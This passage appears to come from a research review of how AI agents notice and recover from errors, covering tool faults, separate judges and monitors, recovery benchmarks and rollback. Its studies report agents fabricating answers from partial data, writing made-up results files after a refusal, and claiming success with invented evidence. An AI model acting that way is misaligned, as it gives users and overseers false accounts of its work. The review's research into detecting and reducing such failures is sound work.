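Researchers can also measure detection by looking at the agent's answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and compared their answers with known correct ones. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, agents gave the right answer in 45.6%, reported that they could not get one in 37.1%, and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer, which the paper calls fabrication, in 17.3%.

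Fabrication was most common when a tool returned only part of the data. In one run, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true figure was $48,750. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with this fault. The fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired, so the rate would probably be higher if it had always taken effect. When the system refused permission, agents honestly reported failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%.

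Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the result caused the difference by injecting different results at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the result was partial, in about 20% when it was empty and in 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. The type explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication, but the two shares are only about 6% and 4%, so most of the variation comes from something else. The choice of model still matters in practice. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%.

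Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the damaged result as soon as it arrives and builds on it. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. This is only indirect evidence, because an agent that noticed the problem might have switched to another source instead. Two other tests also support their account. Telling agents never to invent data reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not on partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. Making agents act without first writing out their reasoning raised the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%. This fits with Kraishan's result if some visible reasoning helps an agent catch bad data and further deliberation adds little.

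### How an error message reaches the model

Noticing an error message doesn't guarantee a sensible response. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave models the same error in different ways. When the error appeared in the tool's reply, where the harness normally puts it, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases after a temporary failure that called for a simple retry. When the researchers restated the error in a note in the user's message and removed the failed call from the history, the same five almost always acted correctly.

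Removing the failed call caused a new problem in the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Even when the note told it not to call any tool again, it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Across all models pooled, keeping the failed call and adding the note afterwards worked best, though it was not the best form for every model.

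Woo and colleagues then built this form into the software that runs the model, along with one sentence of advice, such as that a retry should work. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of broken tools, the note raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps partly because they are scored on the final state of the whole environment, while the note corrects only one decision. The software also had to identify the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors.

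In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the added notes, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the refusal in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another, and in the remaining runs it wrote a results file whose contents it must have made up. The refusal was in the agent's history in every run. Delivering error messages better can therefore improve how an agent responds to them, but it doesn't help with silent errors, which produce no message.

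### Errors in a model's own reasoning

Older research asks whether a model can correct its reasoning without outside information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues argued that it could not. According to the review in Chen, Su and colleagues' *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Huang's team found that a model's unaided revisions often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

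Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could repair an error when someone told them where it was, but could not find it themselves. Other researchers got models to correct themselves by giving them outside feedback, such as the results of running their code, and more recently by training them with reinforcement learning. In 2025, Tsui reported that adding the word "Wait" prompted models to correct errors they otherwise left uncorrected.

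Chen, Su and colleagues tested whether the label on a claim affects whether a model rejects it. They planted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the record of the model's own thoughts and asked the model to check its work. In some conditions, they also repeated the statement word for word in a user's message, a tool's reply or a block of stored memory. When the statement appeared only in its own thoughts, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected it in 30 arithmetic problems. When the memory block repeated the statement, the model rejected it 87% of the time. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and subject, the best label raised the rate of explicit correction by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points.

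The effect is smaller for agents than it looks. The relabelled conditions showed the model the statement a second time, and the researchers attribute part of the gain to setting the copy apart from the rest of the text, whatever its label. They had also planted the error themselves, so the model was not catching its own mistake. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The detection rates above may therefore miss some cases, since both TRAVERSE and Kraishan's study infer noticing from what the agent writes, and a model can disregard an error without saying so.

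Without relabelling, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected the planted statement in 77% of arithmetic problems, compared with 17% for the older Qwen2.5-72B. The unqualified claim from 2023 no longer holds for every model, but these problems were short and contained a single error, and the models were explicitly asked to look for it.

### What a separate judge adds

Rahman and colleagues gave six frontier models the finished trajectories from TRAVERSE and asked them to find the first mistake. The best judge located it exactly in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. On the science runs, which are much shorter, the best reached 63%. Judges often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps of the mistake in 49% of software runs. A small model trained on the researchers' labels, discussed further in the section on success in several attempts, did better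 than the frontier judges.

Judges seem better at deciding whether a run contains a mistake at all, but the best one scored only about two points higher than a judge that flagged every run would. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that had really failed) with recall (the share of failed runs that the judge flagged). On terminal runs, where 541 of 721 had failed, the best judge scored 88% and flagging every run would score 86%. On software runs, where about half had failed, the best judge scored 70% and flagging every run would score 68%.

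The value of retrying depends on c, the share of bad work that a judge rejects, and f, the share of good work it rejects. The published figures imply that on software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of failures and about 55% of correct runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and 17%. The differences, 27 and 15 points, are small. An agent that restarted whenever GPT-5.5 flagged a run would discard more than half of its correct runs.

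Kaynar and colleagues had the same problem when they added a monitor to their agents. In an early version, a language model judged whether each final answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. The researchers replaced most of this judgement with code that checks whether the figures in an answer appear in any tool's output and recalculates simple totals. A stronger language model also advised the agent after errors. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

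The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It intervened only after an error appeared, and a shortened table doesn't produce one. A total calculated from half the rows also passes a check against those same rows. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of their failed runs, but they did not rerun any with such a reader. A judge probably needs information that the agent lacked or ignored, such as the number of rows in the original file, to help with quiet errors.

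### Silent errors in experiments

Machine learning experiments produce many errors that are easy to miss, because a flawed experiment usually still runs and returns a number. The table gives three examples from the hospital task. For the second, suppose that 12% of patients return within a month.

| Error | What the agent sees | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data: some patients are in both the training and the test file | Accuracy that is too high | Stop the script if any patient number occurs in both files |
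| Wrong metric: accuracy, when few patients return | 88% for a model that predicts that nobody returns | Compare the score with that of a constant prediction |
| Mislabelled data: outcomes attached to the wrong patients | Training that finishes normally, with results close to guessing | Compare a sample of rows with the original records |

An agent is more likely to notice a mistake that makes its results worse than one that makes them better. Mislabelled data usually makes results worse, so the agent has a reason to investigate, although it may decide that the problem is just hard. Leaked data makes results better, so an agent trying to build a good model has little reason to look for a mistake.

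Passing tests offer limited reassurance even in ordinary software, where tests are common. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of coding agents on security tasks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Its 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks showed no problem during most incidents, and people reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. In some cases, the language model had turned an error into a fluent, plausible message to the user. This is only one system, but an experiment that an agent wrote an hour ago will usually have far fewer tests.

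Language models can recognise leaked test data when asked to review a study. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several models a published paper on gesture recognition for drone rescue in which the training and test data were not independent. Every model identified the flaw and attributed the reported performance to it. A single flawed paper cannot show how often the models would object to a sound one, and it is easier to doubt a result in someone else's finished work than in one's own. Still, the finding suggests that agents that leak test data may often know enough to catch the mistake.

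Research agents have also made silent errors that nobody planted. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested systems that carry out research projects from idea to result, using set-ups that simulated data leakage. One of them, The AI Scientist v2, committed none of the kinds of leakage the test defined. But in five runs it used only part of the dataset it had received, or made up a new one, although its instructions included scripts for loading the full data. The test did not measure whether systems notice such errors, so it gives no value for c. A check for leakage alone would have passed these runs, but comparing the number of rows loaded with the number supplied would have exposed the smaller datasets.

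## How often agents repair a mistake during a run

Published recovery rates for AI agents range from 8% to 95%, partly because some researchers count repaired errors and others count rescued runs. Some studies also start the agent inside a run that has already gone wrong. Ordinary runs, where nobody planted an error or warned the agent about one, give the evidence that is easiest to interpret.

### Desktop and web tasks

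Duan and colleagues released their labelled runs as a benchmark called ReInBench. It contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs, and the agents repaired 725 of them (52%) without outside help. They repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks. Two language models labelled the errors separately, and three researchers then checked every label against the recorded steps. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have influenced their judgment.

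When agents repaired an error, they usually did so quickly. The median repair took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, and the longest took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. These times leave out the errors that agents never repaired, so a supervisor can't use them to decide how long to wait before stepping in.

The web figure of 32.8% comes from a single agent, which used GPT-5, and from records without screenshots. It may be too low, because a repair visible only on the screen would have been hard to confirm. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports similar rates for two other web agents, which recovered after 36% and 31% of their departures from the path a person had taken. But a departure from one person's path is not always an error.

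Three models worked through nearly the same list of desktop tasks. The last column of the table shows the errors per run multiplied by the share the model left unrepaired.

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them, leaving a third as many unrepaired. On the tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%, so easier tasks don't explain the gap. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer errors unrepaired per run because it made fewer to begin with, so recovery rate alone isn't enough to rank models.

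Agents were more likely to finish a task when they repaired every error, but not when they repaired only some. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some and 20.6% where they repaired none. This would be expected if a single unrepaired error usually spoils a run. Task difficulty probably explains part of the pattern too, since errors in hard tasks are harder to repair and those tasks may also fail for other reasons. Only runs with at least two errors can count as partly repaired, so that group contains more of the harder tasks. The runs that succeeded without any repair presumably contained errors that did not affect the result.

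Duan and colleagues also asked whether agents learn from a repair within the same run. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But a type of error that an agent has already repaired once is probably easy to repair, and the comparison can't separate this effect from learning. The same type of error may also return because the agent removed the effect the first time and left the cause in place.

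Whether an agent will repair an error is partly predictable when the error occurs. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor on up to five steps of history ending at the error. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for repaired and unrepaired errors, was 73% to 74% for the three desktop models. Asking a language model for a prediction instead gave 62% to 73%.

### Solved and failed coding runs

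Snorkel AI analyzed errors that eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, made on 99 coding tasks. Solved runs contained 2.09 errors on average, and failed runs contained 2.71. Agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in solved runs and 73.5% of those in failed runs. That leaves about 0.10 unrepaired errors in a solved run and 0.72 in a failed one. Failed runs had about 30% more errors than solved runs, but about seven times as many unrepaired ones.

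Part of this difference is built in, because an error the agent never repairs often makes the run fail. The labels may also widen it. A language model assigned them by reading the trajectories, and if it could tell that a run had failed, it may have been more likely to label that run's errors unrepaired. Snorkel AI does not report checking the labels against human judgment. It also sells datasets and test environments to AI developers, and its post advises developers to work on recovery as a core skill. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its exact size deserves little weight.

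Agents recovered from 85% of mistakes in using the command line, which made up 37% of all errors, but from only 35% of network errors. A mistyped option usually produces a message that names the option, so the agent can correct it at once. A network error often has a cause that the agent cannot fix. In one example, the computer could not find a server called "waf", and agents recovered from only 16% of the 38 errors of that kind. In the retry formulas, these errors belong to the share m that recurs on every attempt.

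Nearly all of Snorkel AI's example errors leave a message in the record. A labelling process that looks for such errors could easily miss silent ones, which may be why agents appear to have repaired almost three quarters of their errors even in failed runs.

Qwen 3 Coder and Nemotron 3 Nano both made about three errors per task, but Qwen recovered from 83.5% of them and Nemotron from 70.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest errors (2.09 per task) and had the highest recovery rate (87.0%).

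### How long a mistake stays repairable

An agent has to repair a mistake before it ruins the run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much time agents have to do this, using 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, worked in three harnesses and solved the task in 610 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the 1,184 failed runs. Two people then read each failed run in full and settled the final labels, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label).

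The annotators marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure; the point after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and about 16 for the first visible sign. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so most of the work came after the decisive error.

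In one of these runs, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder and didn't discover the mistake until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder held no project.

In the median run, the agent had one step between the decisive error and the loss of recovery, and in 39% of runs it had none. The medians for the two moments are five steps apart because a minority of runs stayed repairable for much longer, 239 of them for over ten steps. The one-step window is far shorter than in the three-state model's illustration, where an unrepaired error took 20 steps on average to end the run. But Zhao and colleagues looked for decisive errors only in failed runs. Errors that leave more time are more likely to be repaired and so drop out of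 that sample, which makes the typical window look shorter than it is for errors in general.

In 71% of solved runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. The median recovery took five steps, while the median failed attempt at recovery took 12. If those solved runs and all the failed runs are counted as the runs that contained an error, agents solved the task in about 27% of them, close to the 30.5% that Rahman and colleagues found for runs with a mistake.

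Solved and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of solved runs and 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a signal appears than on whether the agent acts on it. The comparison favours the solved runs, though, because their agents had the whole run to respond, while half of the failed runs could no longer recover by step 12, often before any sign of the decisive error had appeared.

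Agents ended the run soon after recovery became impossible in only 18% of failed runs. In 24%, the agent detected that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps that agents took after recovery had become impossible. In another 15%, the agent repeated the same failing approach, and these runs accounted for 29% of those steps. Agents also claimed success with made-up evidence in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point where recovery became impossible.

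The causes of the decisive errors help explain why agents repaired the wrong problem. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause, at 31%, was an assumption the agent never checked. For example, one agent read a message that the program "sudo" was not installed and concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder. This belief affected everything it did afterwards.

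Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could intervene in time. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs and asked whether each had passed the point of no return. When it said a run had, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught just 18% of the lost runs when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also knew the main requirements. It flagged under 9% of failures while recovery was still possible.

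These results cover only models from 2025. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or broke off. Some of those runs may have included long, failed attempts at repair, so agents may recover less often than they did in the sample.

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) provides an early measurement of repair. Its harness checked the syntax of every edit an agent made to a program. If an edit was invalid, the harness discarded it, showed the agent the error and asked it to try again. The discussion of retries gave success rates of 90.5% overall and 57.2% after a failed edit, which imply that about 78% of edits succeeded the first time. Of the edits that failed at first, more than four in ten never succeeded, although the harness reported each error immediately and undid the edit.

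Some later agents still got stuck in the same way. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a run in which SWE-agent unsuccessfully tried the same kind of text replacement on one file 183 times before reaching its cost limit. It also reports that weaker models failed more edits than stronger ones such as Claude 4.

Two tests from late 2026 cover newer models, and both start the agent partway through a run that already contains a mistake. For the *CUA-Recovery* benchmark in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks, each to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root mistake. The agent that had made the mistake then continued for up to 100 steps.

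Given three attempts from each of these states, GPT 5.5 finished the task at least once in 19% to 26% of them, depending on the starting point. Kimi-K3 reached at most 23% and Claude Opus 4.8 at most 8%. The researchers built these workflows from shorter tasks, on which GPT 5.5 succeeded 85% of the time, Kimi-K3 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 69%, also with three attempts but from a clean start. Every state comes from a run that the same agent had already failed, so the test leaves out the mistakes it repaired unaided, and the low rates do not show that newer models are worse at repair.

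The test also gives some evidence on whether errors get harder to repair as they age. GPT 5.5 succeeded from 20.1% of the states right after the mistake and from 18.9% of the states 25 steps later, with no steady decline in between. The weaker EvoCUA-32B fell from 6.4% to 2.3%. The later states come from a smaller set of runs, so neither trend isolates the effect of delay.

Noticing the error helped only a little. Averaged over six agents, the success rate was 15.6% when the agent recognised the inherited error and 12.2% when it did not. Many agents identified the problem but left the damaged files or records as they were.

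Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested the same gap between noticing and repairing by varying how much they told the agent about an error. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in customer service and in tasks across personal applications. Many of these errors are silent. For instance, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message. Twelve models then resumed right after each error with no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan.

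The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a plan. Full recovery meant fixing the error, finishing the task and, if there was a user, telling them about the error. Of the 129 errors, the researchers found a working fix for 57, proved that 15 could not be fixed, and could not tell for the other 57. GPT-6.1-sol attempted 37 of the errors with a known fix. Even if all 12 of its unaided recoveries were among those 37, it would have recovered from only about a third of them.

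Telling most models that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference. In the customer-service tasks, the twelve models together corrected the error in 9 of 455 runs without help, 11 when told there was an error, 14 when told where it was and 54 when given a plan. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. Its correction rate rose with each piece of information, from 24% to 29%, 37% and 42%. The retry formulas assume that an agent that notices an error will repair it with probability p. This is far too generous for most of these models, because the agent must also work out what the action changed and how to reverse it.

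### Training agents to recover

Several experiments suggest that training a model directly on recovery makes it repair mistakes more often. Hu and colleagues collected 8,577 trajectories in which an agent had made a mistake and then finished the task, and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to continue from the mistake as the agent had. The trained model recognised an inherited error in 35.2% of attempts, up from 19.9% before training. When it started right after the mistake, it finished the task in 4.7% of attempts, up from 1.2%, but it still finished none when it started 20 or more steps later.

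A copy of the original model, trained on the same amount of text from runs without failures in the same workflows, recognised 23.6% of inherited errors, so most of the gain in awareness came from the examples of recovery and not from extra practice with the tasks. The recovery-trained model also did better from a clean start, solving 24.5% of tasks in three attempts, against 13.8% for the copy and 9.2% for the original.

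*PivotOPD* (2026) reports a larger effect on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers replayed 72 decisive mistakes eight times with each version of the model and counted a replay as recovered if the model completed the task. The untrained model recovered in 8.3% of replays. The recovery rate rose to 20.3% with a standard version of the training method, 45.8% with the researchers' own method without its recovery component, and 72.7% with their full method. Every version faced the same mistakes, so a trained model could not score better by making easier ones. The rise to 45.8% without recovery practice suggests that much of the benefit came from general improvement at the task.

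The same doubt applies to *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let a small model fail at terminal tasks, saved the state of the machine, and had a stronger model finish the work from there. The small model learned from about 6,000 of these rescues, then practised continuing from its own failures through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving the task. Its single-attempt success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. It recovered more often than a version trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method in all five categories of error examined. But it also improved by 20 points on a mathematics competition that involves no damaged files, so better recovery probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

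Ordinary reinforcement learning can help too. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model before and after such training, using 191 histories that ended in a failed tool call. The model corrected the call in its next action in 41.4% of cases after training, up from 27.2% before. This is the easiest kind of repair, since the error has just appeared. All the models here whose size is known were small and started from low repair rates, so the gains may be smaller for a model like GPT 5.5.

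### Why the published rates differ

The table lists the rates from highest to lowest. Local rates measure how often errors were repaired, and outcome rates measure how often tasks were completed despite a mistake. For the figures from *ReflectPO* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra read Qwen3-8B's trajectories in tests of multi-turn tool use and judged whether the agent later recovered from each wrong step.

| Source | Agents and tasks | What the rate counts | Recovery rate |
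|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | Eight models, coding | Local: errors, by model-made labels | 95.0% in solved runs, 73.5% in failed runs |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, software repair | Local: edits that succeed after one failure | 57.2% |
| Duan and colleagues | Three models, desktop | Local: errors | 54.8% |
| *AI Planning Framework* | Two agents, web | Local: departures from a person's path | 36% and 31% |
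| Duan and colleagues | GPT-5, web | Local: errors | 32.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Terminal, software and biology | Outcome: runs with a mistake | 30.5% |
| *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* | One model, tool use | Local: failed calls corrected in the next action | 27.2%, or 41.4% after training |
| Zhao and colleagues | Seven models, terminal | Outcome: runs with an error, calculated from their counts | About 27% |
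| Hu and colleagues | GPT 5.5, desktop | Outcome: own failed runs, best of three attempts | 19% to 26% |
| *ReflectPO* | Qwen3-8B, tool use | Local: wrong steps | 18.7% |
| Dokme and colleagues | GPT-6.1-sol, tool use | Outcome: inherited errors | 16%, or 27% with a repair plan |
| *PivotOPD* | Qwen3-8B, multi-turn tasks | Outcome: replayed decisive mistakes | 8.3%, or 72.7% after training |

The difference between local and outcome recovery is clearest when one study measures both. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of the errors in *SecondChance* but completed the recovery in 27% of cases. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors in customer service but completed none of those recoveries, because it never achieved what the user wanted. A run can also succeed without correcting the error. In the tasks across personal applications, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error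 in place, including some where a duplicate payment remained.

The kind of error probably matters at least as much. Snorkel AI's list includes many failures that produce an error message, and its repair rates are the highest. Dokme and colleagues chose errors that had changed a record, usually without warning, and the twelve models corrected only 2% of them without help. An agent's overall repair rate may therefore mostly reflect how many of its errors produce a message.

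Some repair rates are low because of how researchers chose the runs. Hu and colleagues study only failed runs, while Duan and colleagues include errors that agents fixed along the way. Rates from failed runs describe the mistakes that an agent is worst at repairing, so they can't be used as r in the three-state model, which covers every error in a run.

Differences between domains are harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues found a 22-point gap between desktop and web tasks, but the two groups used different models and harnesses, and the web records contained less evidence. Rahman and colleagues found a larger gap between software repair and terminal work, which calls for similar caution.

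The newest models have some of the lowest repair rates in the table because researchers gave them the hardest tests, but within a single study, newer models do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's repair rate was about 20 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on shared tasks, and GPT-6.1-sol recovered far more often than the other eleven models in *SecondChance*. No study in the table tests several generations of models on the same tasks, so how fast recovery is improving is unknown.

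## Continuing, rolling back or starting afresh after a mistake

An agent that notices a mistake can continue from where it is, return to an earlier point in the run, or start the task again. The best choice depends on whether the mistake affected the environment (the files, settings and running programs the agent works with), the context (the text the model receives before each action), or both. The bad split in the hospital task affected both. It left training and test files that share patients in the environment, and it left the claim that the data is ready in the context. If the agent deletes the files without withdrawing the claim, it may copy the claim into later plans. If it only withdraws the claim, a later command may still load the files.

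A failed command can do harm by staying in an agent's context, even if it changed nothing in the environment. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues that the more often a sentence appears in a language model's context, the more likely the model is to repeat it. This may help explain why agents repeat commands that have just failed.

### Errors come in streaks

In the step labels that Rahman and colleagues collected, errors were more common after a wrong step than after a correct one. In software repair, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In terminal tasks, which they call computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

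A simple Markov chain, like the three-state model but with only two states (a correct step and a wrong one), converts these figures into streak lengths. In software repair, a streak of errors ends at each step with probability 1 − 0.404 = 0.596. The chance that it lasts exactly k steps is 0.404ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.596, so its mean length is 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps. For terminal tasks, the mean is 1/0.419, or about 2.4 steps.

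A short streak of wrong steps doesn't mean the agent has repaired anything. The annotators judged each step on the evidence available at that moment, so an agent that competently trains a model on the badly split table could have that step labeled correct while the table is still wrong. Agents can also start a new streak after an earlier one ends. The 829 terminal runs with an error contained 6,257 wrong steps, about 7.5 per run, or roughly three streaks of average length.

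The chain correctly predicts that about 11% of terminal steps are wrong, but not how the errors are spread across runs. At a 5.3% error rate after correct steps, only about 20% of thirty-step runs would be free of errors, but 55% of the terminal runs were. Differences in run length explain part of this gap. The rest supports the earlier suspicion that errors are concentrated in hard tasks, which would account for some of the rise in the error rate from 5.3% after a correct step to 58.1% after a wrong one.

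The two-state chain also ignores everything before the latest step, so it can't represent an old error that causes another after several correct steps. When a language model sorted the mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones, the fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 39% in the last.

### Taking over a failed run

In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that develops long-running agents, tested whether models could succeed from the point where another model had failed. It had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept only the failed runs. Five stronger models then took over from what those runs had left behind. They solved 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start.

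The choice of tasks probably explains part of this drop, but not all of it. The recovery test includes only tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed, so it leaves out many of the easiest, while the 26.3% appears to cover the whole of Terminal-Bench. If gpt-4o-mini solved 10% of the tasks, and the five models solve all of those from a clean start, their clean-start average on the remaining tasks would be (26.3 − 10)/90, or about 18%. For task choice to explain the whole drop, gpt-4o-mini would have to solve 17% of the tasks, which is a lot for a weaker model, since the lowest of the five scored under 20.2%.

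The models also ranked differently in the recovery test. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, with 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start but came first in recovery. Task selection is unlikely to explain the change, because gpt-4o-mini would have to have solved nearly 15% of the tasks, all of them tasks that Claude solves and GPT-5 doesn't. Chance is more plausible, since a few tasks may determine the order when scores are near 11%. The accompanying paper, *Recovery-Bench*, also reports GPT-5's rise. Both sources cover only models from 2025.

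Letta started the new model in the environment that the failed run had left, either with no history, with a summary of the earlier actions, or with the full list of them. The environment alone lowered scores significantly, adding the summary lowered them further, and adding the full list lowered them most. Selection can't explain the differences among these conditions if they all used the same failed runs. But the history came from a weaker model, and a strong agent's record of its own attempt might be more useful.

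*ContinuityBench* avoids the selection problem by interrupting runs at chosen points and having an agent resume the same task. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, interruption lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. These runs were not selected for failing, so part of the drop on Recovery-Bench may come from taking over unfinished work rather than from the mistakes in it. A summary alone beat a summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the summary alone about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence against passing on the history.

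*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models how a failed attempt left in the context harms a retry. In the model, a task takes T tool calls, each of which fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and ε₁ in one that still contains a failed attempt. The first attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and a retry in the same context with probability (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. *Feedback That Backfires* reports that fitting the model to SWE-bench Verified results gives an ε₁ about seven times ε₀.

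For example, with ten calls and ε₀ = 2%, the first attempt succeeds 82% of the time and a retry in the same context 22%. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 89%, compared with 99% if every attempt had a clean context. But the sevenfold increase in the error rate may overstate the harm of keeping the context. Only tasks that failed the first time are retried, and those are harder on average, so retries would do worse than first attempts even in a clean context. Clearing the context also discards whatever the agent had learned about why it failed.

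### Returning to a checkpoint with notes

In a rollback, the harness returns the agent's files, and possibly its context, to a saved earlier state. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores both and carries a note about the failed attempt back with them. It works in four steps:

1. During the run, the system logs every model response and tool call, and saves a snapshot of the agent's working folder after each one. A checkpoint pairs the context just before a model response with the files at the same moment.
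2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it can ask for a list of up to 80 checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened next. It picks one and writes a note, for example about an assumption that proved false and what to try instead.
3. The system stops the agent, reverses every change to the files since the checkpoint, and rebuilds the context from the log. It doesn't run the old commands again, because that would repeat their side effects. Repeating commands can also produce a different state, as Dokme and colleagues point out for commands that depend on the network.
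4. The system adds all the notes so far to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

Effects outside the working folder, such as a request to an external service, remain.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first unmet requirement. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement, or when five submissions in a row fail at the same one.

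The study compared three responses to a rejected submission. Some agents continued. Others started afresh after each rejection, with the original files, an empty context and a record of earlier failures. Agents with AgentRewind could continue or roll back. The table shows the share of tasks solved, including results for GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Response | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
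|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start afresh with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Roll back with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rollback did best in every column, but on MettleBench starting afresh achieved more than half of rollback's gain over continuing. With GPT-5.4 mini, rollback's 8-point lead over starting afresh was not statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, rollback solved only four more tasks than continuing, and starting afresh did worse than continuing. Rollback's advantage on MettleBench was modest for short tasks and much larger for medium and long ones, where there is more work to save.

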